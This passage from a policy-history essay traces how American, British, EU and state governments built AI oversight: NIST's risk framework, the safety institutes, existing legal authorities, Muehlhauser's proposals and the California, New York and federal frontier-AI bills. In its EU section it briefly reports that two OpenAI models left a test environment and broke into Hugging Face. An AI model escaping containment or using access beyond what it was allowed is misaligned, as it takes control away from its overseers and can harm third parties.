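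A meeting to secure voluntary pledges still needs an occasion. The cybersecurity pledges came after Russian hackers had broken into federal agencies through SolarWinds software and a ransomware attack had shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel line. Social media companies signed the EU code under threat of regulation. In 2021, AI companies had no comparable reason to make promises and Biden had none to ask for them, but ChatGPT had given both a reason by July 2023.

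## Safety institutes and the standards work before them

Governments need expertise to test the models that companies agree to submit. The United States gave this job to NIST, which had been working on AI standards for more than four years when the Commerce Department set up a safety institute there in November 2023. Britain started with a new taskforce and had an institute about six months later. The two institutes did similar work and tested some models together, so comparing them helps show how much the American one drew on what NIST already had.

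### What NIST had before ChatGPT

In February 2019 President Trump ordered federal agencies to help keep the United States ahead in AI, and asked NIST to plan the government's part in writing technical standards. These are rules or guidelines for repeated use, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body. Private organisations write most US standards, and companies follow them voluntarily unless a regulation or government contract makes them binding.

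NIST finished its plan for AI standards, *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), in 179 days. The plan lists nine subjects for standards, including safety, risk management and performance testing. NIST wanted shared benchmarks, auditing tools and testbeds, which are controlled settings where engineers can try out a system. It also recommended training a group of federal employees in AI standards and giving them a career path. According to NIST, a congressional committee then gave the Commerce Department 180 days to report on what it had done about the plan, and on the career path in particular.

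NIST admitted in the plan that people had only a limited ability to measure whether an AI system was trustworthy. It also warned that standards written before anyone understands a technology can be useless and hold back innovation, and that late standards come after companies have built their products around something else. NIST started with definitions and general processes, as an agency worried about both mistakes probably would.

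Congress wrote this work into law on 1 January 2021, in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Under the Act's provisions in U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, NIST had two years to develop a voluntary risk management framework. The Act also allowed it to:

- support research on the safety and robustness of AI systems, including their security and control
- support benchmarks and auditing methods for safety
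- sign contracts with outsiders, including cooperative research agreements.

In August 2022 Congress added a power to set up testbeds for studying how AI systems fail, malfunction or come under attack.

These provisions cover almost everything the safety institute later did. In January 2021 NIST could have asked OpenAI, without new authority from Congress, to sign a research agreement on testing GPT-3, although OpenAI could have refused. The section on NIST doesn't mention catastrophic risk, and "control" appears there in a list of ordinary engineering qualities. Legislators were probably not thinking about people losing control of AI, but the wording is broad enough to include it.

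The Act also authorised $64 million for this work in 2021, rising by a tenth each year to $93.7 million in 2025, or about $391 million in total. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate law. Legislators had little reason to treat the matter as urgent. A few months after the Act passed, *Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2021), a briefing for Congress, reported that most analysts thought general AI unlikely for at least a decade. But it also mentioned people who wanted to slow AI down until research and policy caught up, and others who doubted that the public sector had enough AI specialists.

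### What the risk management framework covered

NIST developed the framework in public. It asked for information in 2021, issued a concept paper that December, released a first draft in March 2022 and took comments on it until the end of April. When the second draft came out on 18 August, NIST (2022) already planned to publish the final version in January 2023, so ChatGPT's later release did not determine the timing. NIST published the final version on 26 January, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release and less than four weeks after the deadline Congress had set.

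A company using the framework works through four functions, which NIST calls govern, map, measure and manage. It settles who is responsible for AI risk, identifies where a system will operate and whom it might harm, tests for those harms, and decides what to do about the results. NIST defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. It left each organisation to decide how much risk to accept, and described the framework as neither a checklist nor a compliance mechanism.

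In the March 2022 draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST wrote that some systems might pose unacceptable risks, and that the question then was whether anyone should build them at all. In the August draft, it wrote more definitely that where "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should "cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently mitigated". The final version keeps this advice in slightly different words. So more than three months before ChatGPT appeared, a federal agency was proposing that companies stop work on AI systems that posed catastrophic risks.

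A few passages in the drafts also bear on loss of control. In March NIST recommended being able to quickly shut down or modify a misbehaving system, though it was discussing factories and roads. In August it noted that AI systems may have emergent properties, meaning behaviour that nobody designed, and that existing methods of measuring risk were inadequate.

A developer in 2022 could have done little with the advice to stop, because NIST didn't explain how to recognise a catastrophic risk. The framework has no test for whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and no threshold at which a company should run one. Some outside researchers were urging NIST to add guidance on general-purpose AI and catastrophic risks. A reviewer from the consultancy Avanade found another problem in the March draft, where NIST advised companies to include AI in their existing risk management. The reviewer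 pointed out that such programmes record risks to the company, so they might leave out harm to everyone else. That is a serious weakness for catastrophic risk, since a developer would bear only a small part of the harm from a pandemic.

NIST became much more specific after Biden's order. By late July 2024, it had finished a report on generative AI, and the new institute had drafted guidance on managing misuse risk (NIST, 2025). The report, a companion to the framework, lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one of 12 risks. The draft guidance recommends that developers estimate how people could misuse a planned model, protect its weights from theft, measure the risk of misuse, and release the model only once that risk is under control. It focuses on deliberate misuse by people, so it offers much less on models that escape control.

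The institute took a general procedure for managing risk, and a sentence about catastrophe, from NIST's earlier work, but its detailed guidance on weapons and stolen model weights was new.

### AI laws that agencies did not carry out

Most of the government was slower than NIST. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, the Stanford researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) examined how agencies had carried out three federal measures on AI: Trump's 2019 order on AI leadership, his 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They released the study in December 2022 and published it at a conference the following August. They divided the measures into 45 requirements and searched for public evidence on each, giving agencies the benefit of the doubt where a requirement was ambiguous. They did the main search in October and November 2022, so the results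 describe the government just before ChatGPT's release.

Lawrence and colleagues could confirm that agencies had carried out only about 27 per cent of the 45 requirements. Agencies had missed the deadline for seven others (16 per cent), and the researchers could not determine the status of the remaining 26 (58 per cent). They give the number carried out as 11, but 12 fits both the percentage and the total.

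The government had met none of the four requirements with deadlines in the AI in Government Act. One required its personnel office to create a job category for AI specialists and estimate how many each agency needed.

The researchers also looked closely at two duties that applied to many agencies: publishing a plan for regulating AI and publishing an inventory of the agency's own uses of AI.

| Duty | Agencies examined | Agencies that had complied by late 2022 |
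|---|---|---|
| Plan for regulating AI | 41 | 5 (12 per cent) |
| Inventory, counting sub-agencies separately | 220 | 52 (24 per cent) |
| Inventory, parent agencies only | 78 | 17 (22 per cent) |
| Inventory, agencies and sub-agencies with more than 400 employees | 125 | 47 (38 per cent) |
| Inventory, parent agencies with more than 400 employees | 37 | 16 (43 per cent) |

The missing plans matter most for the history of policy tools. By May 2021, agencies were supposed to list the statutes that allowed them to regulate AI and the information they already collected from companies. The health department found 11 statutes that directly or indirectly gave it such authority. The Energy Department wrote "None" in every section. The Commerce Department, which includes NIST and BIS, had not published a plan.

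If Commerce had done the exercise thoroughly, its lawyers might have noticed in 2021 that BIS had the power to survey AI developers. But the White House guidance concerned uses of AI rather than the training of models, and it discouraged needless regulation. It is also unclear whether Commerce had to publish a plan, because the researchers asked the government which agencies the duty covered and got no answer.

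Lawrence and colleagues blame a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leaders, made worse by vague instructions. They cite an estimate that under 2 per cent of new machine-learning PhDs went into government in 2020, while 60 per cent went into industry. This is good evidence that an agency would have struggled to hire people to test GPT-3. It explains the missing documents less well, since an agency doesn't need a machine-learning researcher to list its own statutes, and many agencies may not have cared about producing the documents.

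Ben Buchanan's account of Biden's 2023 order supports the same conclusion. He told CSIS in December 2024 that the administration had completed on time every action the order required, and that the government moves much faster when the White House chief of staff cares about something. Buchanan was defending his own record, but if he was even roughly right, many of the same departments improved enormously within two years, and pressure from the White House is a likelier cause than a sudden supply of specialists.

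NIST does fairly well in the Stanford study. Lawrence and colleagues counted its 2019 standards plan among the requirements that agencies had met. They left out the National AI Initiative Act, so NIST got no credit for the framework it was about to finish. NIST had also published an inventory of its own uses of AI, but it listed none, which the researchers found questionable.

### The American institute

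The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute under NIST's existing authority, without a new law from Congress. Much of the institute's early work came from Biden's order, which called for NIST guidance on testing and on generative AI. In March 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute, about 12 per cent of the $85.18 million it had authorised as the maximum for NIST's AI work that year.

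Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, was a White House economic adviser who had helped write Biden's order. Elham Tabassi, who had led work on the risk management framework at NIST, became chief technology officer. Paul Christiano, who ran the work on AI safety, had founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that tested GPT-4 before its release. Buchanan told CSIS that Christiano had helped invent some of the basic techniques of modern AI, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share unreleased models because of this kind of expertise.

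Buchanan also explained why the government had to recruit such people from outside. The Defense Department had paid for much of the early development of nuclear weapons, space technology, radar and the internet, and officials learned about these technologies through close contact with the inventors. Private companies paid for frontier AI, so the government had no similar group of AI experts. It did have weapons experts, whom the institute could borrow from the Energy and Defense departments.

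The institute published its first results in November 2024, when it and its British counterpart reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reported on OpenAI's o1 the following month. In both cases they tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development before its release. The American institute also hosted the first meeting of a ten-member international network of such bodies in San Francisco that November.

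The institute survived Trump's revocation of Biden's order in January 2025, though Kelly left within weeks. NIST's list of its AI mandates marks the 2023 order as rescinded but still cites the 2020 Act that required the framework. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

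Lutnick removed "safety" from the centre's name but kept the tests most relevant to catastrophic misuse. The centre would still test models under voluntary agreements, with an emphasis on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to study foreign AI systems and to guard against burdensome regulation of American technology by other governments.

The NSA was given the lead role in the voluntary reviews of June 2026, rather than the centre. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2026), Daniel Remler called it "a mystery" that the centre was not even a co-lead, given its experience. He also thought putting an intelligence agency in charge might worry allies considering American AI.

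### The British taskforce

Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million (about $125 million at the time), roughly twelve times what Congress later set aside for the American institute's first full year. Ministers modelled it on the taskforce that had bought Covid vaccines. Its first purpose, to build up British expertise in large models and encourage their use, was mostly economic.

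Safety became the taskforce's main subject within about two months. In June Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth as its chair. Hogarth, a technology investor, had recently published a long article against the race to build superhuman AI. He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and hired researchers from universities and AI companies. The same month, Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. No law required them to, and the taskforce negotiated its access. In November it became the AI Safety Institute.

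Britain's equivalent of NIST, the National Physical Laboratory, has set the country's measurement standards for more than a century. In October 2022 it helped to launch an AI Standards Hub with government support. Ministers could have put the taskforce in either organisation, but they built a new team inside the technology department.

The British institute also changed its name, becoming the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on crime and national security and leave out bias and freedom of speech. By then a Labour government had replaced the Conservative one that founded the institute. In December 2024, Leicht considered Britain an exception to the setbacks in AI safety policy at the time, because the new government had mostly kept its predecessor's commitments.

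### Whether the American institute was old or new

The American institute can be seen as an old agency taking on a new task. NIST had a legal duty to work on trustworthy AI, was allowed to develop benchmarks and sign research agreements, and had a published framework to build on. It already tested commercial facial recognition systems. The person who had led work on the framework took a senior post in the institute, and companies were used to working with NIST because it does not regulate them. On this view, officials extended a programme that Congress had approved almost three years earlier, and could have done so sooner.

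The US AI Safety Institute can also be seen as a new organisation that was part of NIST mainly in name. Its director came from the White House and its head of AI safety from a nonprofit, while other departments held much of the knowledge about weapons. AI companies and research groups had developed the tests without much help from NIST's standards work. The Commerce Department announced the institute the day before Britain launched its own, during a summit at which both governments wanted to show progress.

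The first description fits the institute's legal powers, while the second better fits its people and methods. The British case suggests that people and methods mattered more for getting started. Britain had no statute like the 2020 Act and no framework of its own, but it had a budget, recruits and promises of access before the Commerce Department announced anything.

NIST's legal position may have mattered more for the institute's survival. An institute that depended only on Biden's order would have been easy to close when Trump revoked the order, but this one belonged to an agency with its own AI duties in law. Leicht argues that safety institutes met little resistance when governments founded them, and became vulnerable mainly through their links to more controversial policies. The American institute's link to Biden's order created that risk. But British ministers kept their institute through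 a change of government without any comparable law, so an institute can survive without legal protection. NIST's legal duties also did not protect the American institute's original purpose, which Lutnick could change by announcement.

The institutes are among the hardest cases for the lack-of-levers explanation. Either government could have founded a small one in early 2021, though companies would have had less reason to cooperate with it. The lack of good tests for dangerous capabilities was not much of an obstacle, because developing such tests was a large part of the institutes' purpose. In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark advised governments to build this kind of capacity, but neither government did so until 2023.

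## Measures that required new legislation

An American president can set up a testing institute, question an industry or collect promises from companies without a new law from Congress. Specialists' proposals help show how far these existing powers went, because a list of what governments did in 2023 leaves out anything they could not do. Luke Muehlhauser, who had written in 2021 that it was hard to know which policy goals were worth pursuing, published a list of proposals on 17 April 2023.

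In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) proposed measures that he thought would probably reduce existential risk. He believed the United States generally regulated too much, but made an exception for AI because many AI experts thought it might cause human extinction. He was not speaking for Open Philanthropy, and he disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board but owned no shares. As far as he knew, none of the ideas was detailed enough for a government to adopt immediately, though experts had begun drafting details for most of them.

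### How the twelve proposals fit existing law

LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* examines which American statutes could support a system for tracking and licensing AI hardware and models. It deliberately includes some far-fetched candidates. The table draws partly on the paper's findings to sort Muehlhauser's proposals, and some of the placements are debatable.

| Proposal | Nearest existing power in 2023 | Fit |
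|---|---|---|
| Export controls on frontier models | Export Control Reform Act, for unpublished weights | Good |
| Research on making models safe and testing them | Ordinary research funding | Good |
| Research on defensive computer security | Ordinary research funding | Good |
| Antitrust protection for cooperation on safety | Defense Production Act, section 708 | Good |
| Security features in advanced chips | Conditions on export licences | Stretched |
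| Security requirements for frontier models | Federal contracts and consumer protection law | Stretched |
| Required testing, partly by independent auditors | Federal contracts and consumer protection law | Stretched |
| Incident reporting | Defense Production Act, section 705 | Stretched |
| Tracking advanced chips and licensing large clusters | Section 705 for tracking, but not for licences | Fell short |
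| Tracking and licensing the development of frontier models | Section 705 for tracking, but not for licences | Fell short |
| Clearer liability for AI developers | General law on negligence and defective products | Fell short |
| Ways to shut down clusters and training runs quickly | Communications Act of 1934, section 606(c) | Fell short |

The antitrust proposal fits existing law well. Competing companies that share safety research or agree to slow down may fear an antitrust suit. Under section 708, the president can approve a voluntary agreement between companies for national defense, which gives them a legal defense if someone sues them for carrying it out. LawAI thinks such agreements could cover shared safety standards and even a pause in larger training runs. This defense is weaker than the safe harbor Muehlhauser wanted, since a company might still have to go to court, but a president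 could have offered it in 2021.

Export law applies to model weights that a developer keeps private, but generally not to software that anyone may freely download. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software because the rules restricted speech in advance. The government might have a stronger case for restricting weights, since they control what a computer does but are meaningless to a human reader. Muehlhauser also wanted to limit remote access to models, and the Trump administration later tried to do so, relying on a disputed reading of the law.

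The government tried the export proposal twice, with the January 2025 rule on model weights and the June 2026 order against Anthropic, and withdrew both. The research proposals needed no new legal authority, but Congress had to fund them.

For the stretched group, existing law could reach only some companies or some chips. An export licence could require security features in a chip bound for another country, but not in one sold at home. The Federal Trade Commission has sued companies for careless data security, and most cases ended in settlements that required better security and outside audits. LawAI suggests the agency could do the same to AI developers that neglect safety, one case at a time. The president can also attach conditions to federal contracts, as purchasing rules already do for refrigerators that contain ozone-depleting chemicals. A contract could forbid a developer from publishing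 an advanced model without a safety review, but the developer could avoid the condition by refusing federal business.

### Licences, incident reports and liability

A licence differs from a report because the government can refuse it. The closest thing to a licensing power in LawAI's memorandum is Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct contracts and allocate scarce materials for national defense. Officials could in theory reserve chips for developers that met safety conditions, or order other developers to prioritize different work. But no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, including Biden during the Covid-19 pandemic. LawAI calls such a use of Title I unprecedentedly aggressive and considers it unlikely.

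Incident reporting is much closer to what officials already did. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have asked AI developers about accidents in one of its industrial surveys. A permanent duty to report accidents would have been more unusual, because earlier surveys described an industry at a single moment. When Congress renewed the Defense Production Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected that even collecting industrial data in peacetime intruded too far into business. Biden's reporting duty, which Trump ended in January 2025, required companies to share the results of safety tests but not to report accidents.

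LawAI also notes that BIS last assessed the American AI sector in 1994. That assessment shows that officials could study AI companies without a compute threshold, although the industry was very different in 2023.

Liability mostly depends on courts and legislatures. People harmed by an AI system could already sue for negligence in 2023, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that a judge might treat heavy use of training compute as evidence that a developer should have foreseen the harm. But nobody knew how courts would divide responsibility between a developer and a criminal who misused its model. Muehlhauser wanted clear rules that would encourage companies to spend more on safety. A president cannot create such rules by executive order, and courts could take many years to develop them case by case.

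Existing law was weakest on emergency shutdown. In a war or national emergency, section 606(c) of the Communications Act lets the president shut down certain devices that emit radio waves and could help with navigation over more than five miles. A lawyer could argue that this definition covers most computers and data centres, but no president has used the power. Muehlhauser also wanted large clusters to have a power switch that works without a network, and section 606(c) would not require owners to install one. He pointed out that the lack of a cut-off had worsened a fire that destroyed a data centre in Strasbourg.

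### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The European Union wrote several of these ideas into the AI Act, which its legislators adopted in June 2024. The relevant rules, Articles 51 to 55, had no counterpart in the Commission's 2021 proposal:

- Article 51 contains the compute threshold and the test of high-impact capabilities, which together pick out models with "systemic risk".
- Article 52 gives a company two weeks to notify the Commission that a model meets the test.
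- Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Some open models are exempt from part of this.
- Article 54 makes providers from outside the EU appoint a representative there, again with an exemption for some open models.
- Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

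Much of the AI Act came from earlier EU law. Product-safety rules already required manufacturers to keep technical files and foreign manufacturers to have local representatives, and they allowed officials to remove dangerous goods from the market. The Digital Services Act was the closest model for the systemic-risk rules. It requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", identifies these platforms by size, and puts the Commission in charge of supervision. It also requires a yearly independent audit, which Article 55 of the AI Act does not.

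Biden's order may have influenced the compute threshold, since he signed it less than six weeks before the EU agreement. But EU negotiators could also have taken the idea from the same researchers.

The main novelty was regulating models before anyone had decided how to use them. Product-safety law usually requires a product to be safe for its intended use, which is hard to assess for a model that can write poems, find software flaws and explain chemistry. The Digital Services Act covers platforms that distribute content to the public, so it did not give the Commission general power over model developers. The EU therefore needed a new law more than the United States did, at least for compulsory reporting.

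Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. One of its commitments requires them to say who owns each risk, who oversees it, who supports and monitors the work, and who checks it independently. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) notes that the commitment reflects good practice in other safety-critical industries.

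Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

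The office still depends heavily on what companies disclose. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) quotes a leading member of the European Parliament complaining that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents had occurred and what they had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers, who wanted the EU itself to check companies' claims about compute and test results because the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about their own models.

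### California and New York

California came close to a stronger law in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, be able to shut them down promptly and pay for annual outside audits, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He considered it too broad and not properly based on risk, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade group CCIA.

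Newsom then appointed a group of experts, and Wiener drafted a new bill, SB 53, from their recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described it as much narrower than SB 1047. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology companies' lobbying weakened the law, which lost safety and liability provisions before it passed.

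In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that bills in California, New York and Michigan had shifted from liability toward transparency, partly because SB 1047 had been so controversial.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large frontier developers must register with a new state office and publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the state's public records law will not cover the incident reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Officials opened registration on 10 November 2026, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*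 (2026) reports that the attorney general announced an enforcement team a week later.

New York's definition of catastrophic risk covers much the same dangers as Biden's order, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. New York adds a threshold, counting a risk only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in one incident. The definition also includes crimes such as murder or theft that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. New York copied California's law, and The New Republic quotes similar language from it.

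Other parts of the new laws came from finance and from the companies themselves. New York uses the same revenue test as California to identify large developers. A Carnegie Endowment paper (June 2025) recommended regulating large AI companies instead of individual models, noting that American law already regulates at the company level in finance and insurance. New York placed its AI office in its financial regulator, which had long required banks and insurers to report serious cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange the AI reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

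Brookings finds that much of California's law legally requires practices that major companies already claimed to follow. This was still a change, because a company could now break the law by abandoning them. California also made developers publish their safety plans, which Biden's reporting duty could not easily do because section 705 normally keeps answers confidential. A president also could not have protected employees of private AI companies from retaliation by surveying those companies.

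California's legislators passed SB 53 before there were reliable tests of dangerous capabilities. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explains that they meant the law to produce evidence for later policies. Companies design and disclose their own precautions, and officials then try to verify the claims. This approach is evidence that legislation did not have to wait for better measurement.

### Proposals still waiting for a law

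Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Of Muehlhauser's twelve ideas, incident reporting has gained the most support from legislators, while licensing and clearer liability have made little progress.

Support for shutdown powers grew in 2026. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend policies on kill switches, mandatory independent checks and auditors who work inside AI companies. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, said her state could also require a kill switch (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

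Members of Congress from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The bill includes independent audits and incident reports, and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the sponsors, the developer could demand a fast hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Each violation could cost up to $10 million a day. The bill would also bar federal officials from restricting a frontier model because of such a risk in any other way, which would limit improvised uses of older laws.

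LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill after its referral to committees on the day its sponsors introduced it. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Both proposals would also override some state AI laws. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

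### The selection problem

Legislation is slow, so governments that want to act quickly usually choose measures that don't need it. BIS surveyed AI developers within three months of Biden's order. In California, almost two years passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and SB 53 taking effect. In the EU, 52 months passed between the first proposal and the start of duties for general-purpose models, and enforcement took another year.

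This creates a selection problem for anyone who judges existing powers by what governments did in 2023. Suppose officials had wanted all twelve of Muehlhauser's measures and had spent the first year on the four that fit existing law well. All four of that year's actions would have rested on existing law, even though it fully supported only four of the twelve measures. The actual record has the same weakness, since the only main measure of 2023 that needed a legislature's vote was a bill already under way before ChatGPT.

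Moses explains that new California laws usually take effect the following January, so anyone who wants results within six to twelve months needs a two-thirds vote for an urgency bill, a place in the budget, an executive order or emergency powers. In 2026, Newsom used an executive order. At the federal level, LawAI similarly expected a major AI law to take months or years and thought officials would have to rely on existing powers until then.

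Starting from a list of proposals only reduces the problem. Muehlhauser left out controls on chip exports because the United States had already imposed them, so his list understates what existing law could do. He also chose measures for their effect on existential risk, and a minister with more modest aims might have found existing law sufficient. CSET's *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* argues that using existing powers is the most effective approach, at least in the near term.

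### Whether one usable tool is enough

The selection problem weakens any claim that old powers were adequate, but it does much less to support the explanation that officials lacked usable tools. One case of officials successfully using an existing tool refutes that explanation, even if selection makes such cases look more common than they were. BIS, for example, surveyed AI developers under a 1950 statute, and it could have done so in 2021.

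The lack of licensing and shutdown powers may explain why governments did not block dangerous models before 2023, but it does not explain why they waited to take milder steps, such as surveys. One could argue that the missing powers were the ones that mattered, because a survey cannot stop a model's release and so hardly counts as a tool against catastrophe.

The first new laws also count against the explanation that officials held back mainly because they lacked strong powers. If that were the reason, the laws should have supplied those powers. The EU did give the Commission power to restrict a model. But Newsom vetoed the bill with shutdown and audit duties, and California and New York settled on reports and published plans, much of which Biden had already tried to obtain or companies had already promised. When the US government forced two frontier models off the market in June 2026, California's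 new law had been in force for five months, but officials used an export statute from 2018.
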